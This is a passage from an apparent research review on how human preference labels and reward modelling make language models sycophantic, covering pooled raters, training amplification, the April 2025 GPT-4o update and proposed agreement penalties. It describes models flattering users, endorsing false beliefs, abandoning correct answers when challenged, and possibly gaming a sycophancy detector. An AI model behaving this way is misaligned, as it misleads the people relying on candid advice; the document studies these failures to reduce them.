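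Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. The closest comparison between people who wrote the prompts and outsiders is in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), a study mainly about spoken replies. The researchers took two replies to each of 100 PRISM prompts and had about nine new people rate each reply in written form. The prompt writers' own ratings averaged 0.41 points lower than the new raters' on the 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82).

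This is weak evidence against the conjecture. Broukhim and colleagues had left out the conversations that PRISM participants held about values or controversial subjects, and screened out anything upsetting, so prompt authors had little to feel defensive about. They also compared average ratings, not preferences between agreeing and correcting replies. If the two kinds of reply were equally common, authors who rated agreeing replies ten points higher than outsiders did, and correcting replies ten points lower, would have had the same average as the outsiders. A proper test would have authors and outsiders judge the same pairs of replies to prompts that contain a mistake or a doubtful plan.

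### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

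OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

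On this account, giving the clicks more weight could shift the reward towards flattery even if the clicks favoured flattery no more than before. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 1 higher on the clicks. The combined reward favours the candid reply if the clicks have less than a third of the total weight, and the flattering reply if they have more. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

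Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the click signal. The first account mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training, so clicks alone may not have been enough.

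It is also unclear from the accounts who clicked. The effect could have come from a mild liking for agreement among most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, or from a strong liking among the few who click often. The episode is good evidence that feedback from the targets of flattery can be risky, but it provides no evidence on whether differences between those targets mattered. It also shows that users' immediate reactions can differ from their later ones, which is why OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

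### Labels that change from one day to the next

Some labels may not reflect a lasting preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same PRISM participant had given to nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs, about 20%. One participant gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite answer to "Hello".

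The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of them, as with the greeting, and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. For instance, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Similarly, a rater could find a candid reply about a coffee van honest one day and discouraging the next.

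Inconsistent raters can also change the overall result. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters judged the prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

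The size of this effect is uncertain. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. Someone who rates almost everything 100 will look both very consistent and very strict, which could produce part of the link between consistency and strictness. Finally, the raters were judging harm, and inconsistent raters might be no fonder of flattery than anyone else.

If raters sometimes answer at random, the reward for flattery shrinks. For example, a rater who would otherwise choose the flattering reply 80% of the time chooses it 72.5% of the time if they pick at random in a quarter of comparisons. The reply's log-odds advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.97. Tired or distracted raters may instead accept praise more readily, as some people did in the experiments on mental load. In that case, the reward for flattery grows.

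Developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Developers would have to show raters some of the same comparisons again to tell susceptible raters from erratic ones.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress could bias labels in a particular direction. Paid raters may work under pressure or move between ranking replies and reviewing disturbing material, and this strain could change which replies they prefer, for example by making immediate, intense emotional validation more appealing. This would be a change within each rater, unlike a stable difference in susceptibility, and the validating replies need not agree with anything the user believes.

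Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but present no data on raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less of it concerns people who rank supportive replies.

If strain makes raters more likely to choose flattering replies, collecting more labels would not remove the bias. Suppose raters choose the flattering reply 55% of the time when rested and 70% when strained, and they are strained for half of their labels. The overall share would settle at 62.5%, however many labels the developer collects. Comparing raters with one another would not expose the bias either, because people working under the same conditions would tend to shift in the same direction and still agree.

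## How different raters are combined into one reward

A pooled reward, learned from all raters' labels as if one person had supplied them, does not measure the raters' average susceptibility. Both panels in the opening example led to a reward that put flattery ahead by 0.41. Every rater on the first panel had log-odds of 0.41 for preferring flattery, but on the second panel half had 2.20 and half had −0.85, an average of 0.67.

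### From individual choices to a pooled reward

Let d_i be rater i's log-odds of preferring a flattering response to a candid one that is otherwise equally good. The rater's chance of choosing the flattering response is σ(d_i), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns log-odds into a probability. If N raters supply equal numbers of labels, and there are enough labels for chance to average out, the flattering response wins a share p of the comparisons:

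p = [σ(d_1) + σ(d_2) + … + σ(d_N)] / N

With only two responses, the reward model has one number to learn, the gap g between their scores. Training picks the g that makes the labels most probable, which means maximising

p ln σ(g) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this expression is p − σ(g), so the maximum is where σ(g) equals p. Solving for g gives

g = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The learned gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled choice rate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this. Training brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to the observed ones, and matches them exactly whenever a single set of scores can reproduce them.

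The gap differs from the average of the d_i because σ is nonlinear. Raising a rater's log-odds from 0 to 1 raises their chance of choosing flattery from 50% to 73%, but raising them from 3 to 4 only raises it from 95% to 98%. Strengthening a rater's already strong preference therefore hardly changes the pooled reward.

### Even splits and hostile minorities

The table applies the formula to three groups of raters.

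| Raters' log-odds | Average log-odds | Share choosing flattery | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at +0.4 | +0.4 | 59.9% | +0.40 |
| Half at +2.4, half at −1.6 | +0.4 | 54.2% | +0.17 |
| 80% at +0.75, 20% at −4 | −0.2 | 54.7% | +0.19 |

These numbers are invented. No known public dataset measures d_i for flattery, and according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets with several raters per comparison keep each person's label. MultiPref does, with labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on about half of them, but two labels per comparison provide little information about how much either expert favors flattery.

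Splitting the raters evenly between +2.4 and −1.6 leaves their average at +0.4 but cuts the learned gap by more than half. Any symmetric spread around a positive average shrinks the gap, because moving half the raters up the curve adds fewer percentage points than moving the other half down removes. If the two halves were far enough apart, one would always choose flattery, the other never would, and the gap would be almost zero.

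However, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that a symmetric spread cannot make the gap negative. If the average log-odds were zero, every rater at +2 would have a counterpart at −2. Their chances of choosing flattery would add up to 100%, so the pooled rate would be 50%. Raising everyone's log-odds by the same amount to make the average positive can only increase that rate.

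When preferences are unevenly spread, the reward can favour flattery even though the average preference is against it. This happens, for example, when 80% of raters mildly like flattery and 20% nearly always reject it. Even if that 20% never chose the flattering response, its reward advantage would only fall from 0.19 to 0.17. Aouad and colleagues give a similar example in which 70% of users have log-odds of +1 in favour of a response, and the response wins however strongly the other 30% oppose it.

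Pooling can also work against flattery. If 80% of raters had log-odds of −0.75 for preferring the flattering response and 20% had +4, the average would be +0.2, but the learned reward gap would be −0.19. The small group who love praise would have less influence on the pooled reward than on the average log-odds, making the reward less sycophantic than that average.

The average log-odds may not be a better target. The Bradley–Terry model treats a consistent choice as a strong preference, but a rater with a good checklist may reject flattery 98% of the time without feeling strongly about it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also give an example where ignoring those people does harm. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of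 its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which badly hurts the few who need them.

Like the Pell Grant information, candid advice can matter most to a small group, such as the few users about to spend their savings on a coffee van. Low-income students know they want to hear about grants, but someone attached to a bad business plan may strongly prefer praise, so giving more weight to strong preferences would not protect that person.

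### Raters who supply more labels

Each rater's choice probability counts in proportion to their share of the labels. Suppose 20% of raters have log-odds of +2 of choosing the flattering response and the rest have log-odds of −0.5. If all raters supply the same number of labels, the flattering response wins 47.8% of comparisons, which puts it behind by 0.09 in log-odds. If the susceptible 20% supply 60% of the labels, it wins 67.9% and is ahead by 0.75.

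Each susceptible rater would have to label six times as many comparisons as each other rater to reach 60%. But the flattering response moves ahead at a much smaller imbalance, once the susceptible raters supply a little over 24% of the labels, or about 29% more labels each than the other raters.

Some raters supply far more labels than others. About 20 workers, for example, supplied most of Anthropic's early labels. This imbalance affects the average only if the busiest raters are more or less susceptible to flattery than the others, which could happen by chance or because of how they work. Bai and colleagues report that workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster than the others. In the psychology experiments, people who had to judge quickly were more favourable to praise. If fast workers also judge hastily, the raters most swayed by flattery would supply the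 most labels, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A developer could correct the imbalance by capping the number of labels per person or giving less weight to each label from a prolific rater. Either method requires a record of who supplied each label but no estimate of anyone's susceptibility.

Combining labels before training can also enlarge the gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers keep only the majority verdict on each comparison. With 80% of raters at +0.75 and 20% at −4, the flattering response wins 54.7% of individual votes. If the developer instead keeps only the majority verdict of five randomly chosen raters on each comparison, it wins about 59% of the verdicts, and its lead in reward grows from 0.19 to 0.35.

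### What pooled labels cannot reveal

If flattery wins 54.7% of comparisons, a developer cannot tell whether every rater slightly likes it or a majority who mildly like it have outvoted a minority who strongly dislike it. Raters' average log-odds of choosing flattery would be +0.19 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. Recruiting more raters would not help if each of them judged the comparison only once. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by people's average preference from pooled choices, even with unlimited data.

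Pooled labels also don't show whether preferences vary between people or within one person over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same averaging formula for a rater whose preferences shift with stress or fatigue. A rater with log-odds of +2.4 on tired days and −1.6 on rested days supplies, over time, the same mixture of labels as two raters with stable, opposite tastes. The pooled reward is therefore the same whether susceptibility to flattery is a lasting trait or a passing mood, as long as the overall mixture of labels doesn't change.

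Asking raters to judge the same pair of responses twice would help show whether they differ from one another. If everyone had log-odds of +0.19, about 50% of raters would give the same answer both times. With the mild majority and hostile minority, 64% would, because the hostile raters would nearly always repeat their answer.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats it would take to recover the average. One of their methods uses the fact that log-odds equal an endless sum. If a rater chooses flattery with probability p, and q is 1 − p, then

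ln(p / q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

One label per rater is enough to estimate only the average of p − q, and each repeat label makes it possible to estimate one more term. The later terms matter most for raters with strong preferences, so single labels understate those preferences. For the mild majority and hostile minority, the method would need about 15 labels per rater on the same comparison before its estimate was negative on average, as the true average is.

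The number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the difference to be detected gets smaller, but real datasets rarely have even a few. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The calculation also assumes that a rater's repeated choices are independent, but people who remember their last answer may repeat it.

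### More than two responses

With only two responses, the one that wins more labels always gets the higher reward. This isn't guaranteed with three or more responses, because one set of scores has to fit all the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when hidden context affects the labels, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average chance of being preferred to another response drawn at random from the dataset.

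The reasoning is similar to the two-response case. Halpern and colleagues show that the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal its observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same rivals, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their observed win rates.

Suppose a dataset contains three responses about the coffee van: the flattering one, the candid one and a vague one. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank the candid response first, the flattering one second and the vague one last. The other 45% dislike criticism and rank the flattering response first, the vague one second and the candid one last. Raters always follow their rankings and judge every pair equally often.

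| Response | Against flattering | Against candid | Against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Candid | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| Vague | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of raters prefers the candid response to either the flattering or the vague one, but the flattering response has the highest average and gets the highest reward. The best-fitting scores put the flattering response 0.53 above the candid one. Without the vague response in the dataset, the flattering response would have scored 0.20 below the candid one.

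*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when raters with different preferences each follow the Bradley–Terry model, their combined preferences do not, in general, follow it. In one of the paper's examples, two kinds of user disagree about three responses, and increasing the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. If all raters had the same Bradley–Terry preferences, the gap between two responses would not depend on what else was in the dataset. When raters differ, whether the reward favours flattery can therefore depend on which other responses the developer happened to sample.

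Language models make this dependence worse by producing many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can change the rewards of unrelated responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

The Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 55% who prefer candour pretended to like the flattering response least, its average win rate would fall to 45% and the candid response would come first. Paid workers have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

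Borda counts tend to favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues describe one group that strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group that strongly prefers short ones and a third that slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win the Borda count, although long and short ones have higher average rewards. Similarly, a pooled reward could favour a warm response with a few gentle reservations over both lavish praise and blunt criticism. That compromise is sycophantic if the reservations leave out the problem with the sales target.

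Raters sometimes disagree because they notice different things. A rater who overlooks the sales target may choose almost at random, even though the candid response is much better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that under a Bradley–Terry model, such a near-even split implies that the responses are almost equally good. If all raters are equally attentive, this only rescales the rewards. If some are more attentive than others, their choices may not fit any single set of scores, and the fitted reward can rank two responses in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair.

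A strong preference about one response affects the reward differently from a strong preference held by one rater. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each pair. Suppose a model writes ten agreeing responses, and raters compare each with the same correction. Nine of them each win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Agreeing responses win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 below the correction's. The nine milder ones still score 0.41 above the correction, so a negative average gap does not mean that every agreeing response scores below it.

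All these results assume unlimited labels, and the Borda result also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Real reward models score responses by shared features, so changing the reward for praise in one response changes it in many others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that sharing features can make a reward model rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every rater agrees on. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

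### How large the distortion might be

In theory, pooling different raters' labels can do a lot of damage. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility people could lose when a developer trains a model for the "mythical" single user implied by pooled labels. Each person's utilities range from 0 to 1, and β is the log-odds that someone chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. When β is large, the best policy can provide at least about β times as much average utility as the pooled one, even without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, this ratio can grow exponentially with β. These results describe worst cases constructed to make pooling fail.

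Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on real labels. In half of Anthropic's dataset, raters judged which response was more helpful, and in the other half they judged which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4% and the combined one for 25%. The raters had different instructions, which probably divided them more sharply than differences in taste would.

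Aouad and colleagues studied differences between people by using GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 raters, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated raters judged 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A standard pooled reward disagreed with the group's average preference on about 12% of pairs. Training on the same labels with a different method reduced this to 8%, so at least some of the error came from how the standard method combines raters.

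On a typical pair of responses, two simulated people differed by only 10 percentage points in their chance of choosing a given response. Differences of this size barely matter when there are only two responses. If half the raters chose flattery 55% of the time and half chose it 65% of the time, their average log-odds would be 0.410 and the learned gap would be 0.405. Most of the error therefore probably came from fitting one scoring rule to thousands of pairs. Aouad and colleagues show that pooling raters in this setting can mislead even if they differ symmetrically.

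Real people may differ more than a language model's imitations of them, and may differ more about flattery than about helpfulness in general. But if the spread in susceptibility is roughly this small, who supplies the most labels and which responses they compare matter much more.

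## How training enlarges a small preference for agreement

If raters choose the flattering response 60% of the time, the trained model can end up flattering much more or much less often than that. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training and how hard training pushes it towards high scores. Shapira and colleagues derive this relationship mathematically, taking the learned reward as given.

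### How the reward changes the mix of responses

In the ideal solution to the training problem set out earlier, where a larger β means a stronger push towards high scores, the model can still produce every response it could produce before, but the probabilities change. Each response's old probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

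Z is the average weight of the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose the starting model flatters 30% of users who ask about plans like the coffee van, and every flattering response scores 0.40 more than every candid one. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4. The odds go from 30:70 to about 222:70, so the trained model flatters about 76% of these users.

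The table repeats this calculation for the three groups of raters whose labels produced gaps of 0.40, 0.17 and 0.19 when pooled.

| Raters' log-odds of preferring flattery | Raters' choices that favour flattery | Learned gap | Flattering responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at +0.4 | 59.9% | 0.40 | 76% |
| Half at +2.4, half at −1.6 | 54.2% | 0.17 | 50% |
| 80% at +0.75, 20% at −4 | 54.7% | 0.19 | 52% |

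The first two groups have the same average log-odds, but disagreement within the second lowers the final share of flattery from 76% to 50%. The third group's average log-odds are −0.2. A reward gap equal to that average would have cut flattery to about 14%, but the pooled reward raises it to 52%.

Differences between raters matter this much only because the example uses large, invented ones. With the earlier split of 55% and 65%, pooling would change the final share by about half a percentage point. The strength of the training matters more. Doubling β to 10 would bring the first group's model to 96% flattery and the second group's to 70%.

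The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it had flattered only 1% of the time, a gap of 0.40 with β = 5 would raise that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

### Weak and strong pressure

Real responses of the same type do not all get the same score. In general, training makes a model more sycophantic when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues express this as a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

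change in agreement rate = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Agreement is 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief. The covariance is taken over the starting model's responses.

Under weak pressure, a response's weight is roughly 1 + β × reward, so it is enough to compare average rewards. If p is the starting share of agreeing responses, then

change in agreement rate ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

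With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.40 and a starting share of 30%, agreement rises by about 0.8 percentage points.

Strong pressure can reverse the result, because the exponential gives a few very high scores enormous weight. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually tactful, score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.15. With β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37% of responses. With β = 2, it falls from 30% to 13%, because a score of 3 has a weight of about 403, compared with about 7 for a score of 1.

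More worryingly, training can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. If all corrections score 1, and 5% of agreeing responses are charming enough to score 3 while the rest score 0, corrections score 0.85 higher on average. Agreement falls to 24% with β = 1 but rises to 55% with β = 2. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

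Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, behaves a little differently. It multiplies each response's probability by

N × U^(N−1)

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. Only the ranking matters, so the size of a gap has no effect unless it changes which responses come out on top.

In the coffee-van example, all responses of one type score the same, so best-of-4 selection returns a flattering response unless all four are candid. All four are candid 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so 76% of the selected responses are flattering for all three groups of raters. Disagreement among raters that shrinks the score gap without reversing it would not lower this share. In practice, the scores of flattering and candid responses overlap, so a smaller gap would lower it somewhat.

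### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to raters' average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one. They call this average, which gives more weight to responses the starting model writes more often, the mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = average of ln[P(agreeing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred)]

As noted earlier, B equals the average reward gap when the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices. When it does not, the guarantee is weaker:

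reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on these pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is two percentage points and the probabilities stay between 10% and 90%, the amount to subtract is 0.22. If the bias is 0.40, the gap is therefore at least 0.18.

When the fit is worse, the learned gap can even have the opposite sign from B. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07. In the earlier example with a vague third response, the reversal went the other way.

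### A test with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on prompts, mostly about factual questions, that pressured the model. In some, the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the responses.

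The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them, which is a high rate for a reward meant to encourage good answers. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

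The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. Some of this effect was inevitable because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the responses. But they had measured the gap on responses written to instructions, and it also predicted how sycophancy changed in another model's ordinary responses, which is more informative.

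They also compared that second model with a version already trained with reinforcement learning, and the trained version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward they had measured.

Style may explain part of the gaps. The instruction to support the user probably made responses more encouraging and less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. In one of three prompts they picked at random, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct.

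### Agreement that comes before preference training

A model could also learn to agree without being influenced by raters. People who write to each other often share opinions, and a text that expresses a view usually goes on to support it. A model trained to predict human text might therefore continue a user's message by agreeing with it.

An early study supported this explanation. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions and asked which side of an argument the model supported. Large models already tended to side with the user before any preference training, and this tendency increased with model size. More RLHF did not clearly increase or reduce it.

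Later results were mixed, as Yao and colleagues describe. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's large base models, which had only learned to predict text, and found that instruction tuning increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviours as one. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. The first behaviour is moving towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and every base model did this when the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and post-training mostly preserved that order. The second behaviour, giving up an answer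 after the user objects, mostly develops during post-training. The 2022 study measured the first behaviour, so it provides little evidence about the second.

Counting changed answers can also mislead. An answer changes only if the claim shifts the model toward the suggested answer by more than the original answer's lead over it. A shift of 2 in log-odds would change the answer if the lead were 1, but not if it were 3. Post-training made these leads about two to twenty times larger, so finished models changed their answers less often when the claim was in the prompt, even though it shifted them at least as much in most cases.

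Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute more of the sycophancy to post-training. In four of five model families, the base model switched from a right answer to a suggested wrong one only 0.2–4% as many times as the finished model. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model switched more often than the finished one. Its developers had used finished models to filter and write some of its pretraining text, which might explain the difference. The comparison uses counts, so a base model that got fewer questions right also had fewer right answers to abandon. Most of the seven cues in the study, such as wrong worked examples, did not involve a user's opinion.

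Even if post-training is responsible, raters' preferences may not be the cause. Yang and colleagues found that social sycophancy changed most when models learned to imitate example replies. Across three model families, rates on *ELEPHANT* rose from 41–53% to 75–84% at that stage, and preference training then changed them by between −2 and +4 percentage points. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during later training on verifiable rewards, which uses no preference labels.

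There were also 7 to 43 times as many example replies as preference pairs. But the preference data did push toward sycophancy, as expected. In all three families, the preferred responses on average activated the model's internal direction for sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of preference training in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues had tested, abandoned a correct answer when challenged. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues found an increase of only 3.3 points on their own test of changed answers, but the model was already abandoning about 60% of its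 correct answers before DPO. Their test used mathematical and medical questions and more elaborate rebuttals, which may explain the high starting rate.

No human rater chose the pairs in OLMo 3's preference data. In about half of them, the preferred response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone made OLMo give in more often, to 35% of challenges, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced that to 0.6%.

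The preferred responses in the full dataset did not agree with users more often, though. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. OLMo seems to have picked up the large model's general tendencies, including giving in to users, from many small differences between the responses, even though the pairs hardly ever showed that behavior.

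This is a problem for the idea that sycophancy must start with a visible preference for agreement in the labels. It is consistent with the reweighting formula, which applies to any reward, whatever its source. DPO trains a model as if it were following a reward, and that implied reward could still favour giving in when a user objects. But differences in human raters' susceptibility to flattery could affect a model trained this way only indirectly.

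Model size may affect sycophancy in the same way. Blank and colleagues found that larger finished models often gave in more, so using them to write the preferred responses can pass sycophancy on to the model being trained. Yao and colleagues found that claims in the prompt had similar effects on base models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters. Size alone therefore does not seem to explain deference on factual questions, although the 2022 study found that it mattered for opinions.

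### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly, by subtracting a fixed amount from any response that agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

They derive the smallest λ that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses)

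If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. Of all the models that meet this condition, the one trained with this penalty provably stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. When all responses of one type score the same, the penalty λ equals the reward gap. In the coffee-van example, penalties of 0.40, 0.17 and 0.19 would each return the model to 30% flattery. The developer would not need to know who supplied the labels or how much the raters disagreed.

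The penalty removes only the increase in sycophancy, so a model that was already sycophantic after imitating example replies would stay that way unless the developer chose a larger λ.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds the average rate steady. The average can stay steady even when agreement rises sharply on some prompts. Suppose the gap is +0.40 on a third of prompts and −0.40 on the rest, with β = 5 and a starting rate of 30%. Agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to about 5% on the second, for an average of 29%. Because the average did not rise, the single penalty would be zero, and a third of users would get a far more sycophantic model.

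The penalty also depends on a detector that can reliably recognise both that the user is wrong and that the response endorses the mistake, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a plan by what it leaves out. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector could lead the model to exploit its errors. For example, a model might stop writing "you're right" about the coffee van but still endorse the plan by suggesting names for it.

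Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a penalty of this general kind. To detect sycophancy, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input, on about 400 labelled examples. They added questions with known answers, where agreeing with a user who was right did not count as sycophantic, because examples about opinions alone would have taught the probe to treat any agreement as sycophantic.

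They then asked a model for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured sycophancy by how much the user's opinion changed how positive the feedback was. When they used UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and AI-generated preferences, to choose the best of up to 32 responses, the feedback became more sycophantic. When they subtracted the probe's score from the reward, the same selection made the feedback less sycophantic.

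A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Starling-RM was trained only on AI-generated preferences, so Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may have avoided the bias of human raters. But it was also smaller than UltraRM, and the model that generated its training preferences was itself somewhat sycophantic, so comparing the two reward models does not isolate the effect of human raters.

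The experiment is encouraging but does not test the minimal penalty. Papadatos and Freedman set the strength of their penalty by a rule of thumb, making the probe's contribution vary three quarters as much as the reward. Their test also involved users who liked a poem, not users who held a false belief. They used only best-of-N selection, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the probe than reinforcement learning does, and they note that probes can be brittle. They left measuring any harm to the model's other abilities for later work. Shapira and colleagues derived their penalty without training a model on it, so they have not shown how much of the ordinary benefit of preference training it would preserve.

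## Modelling each rater's response to flattery

A rater-level model gives each rater their own parameters and uses the labels to estimate how much flattery sways each person. A developer can then leave that influence out of the reward. A penalty on agreement, by contrast, changes the reward without using any information about the raters.

### The susceptibility model

Let q be the quality of a response and f a measure of how much it flatters the user. For rater i, the log-odds of choosing response A over response B are

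log-odds = [q(A) − q(B)] + s_i × [f(A) − f(B)]

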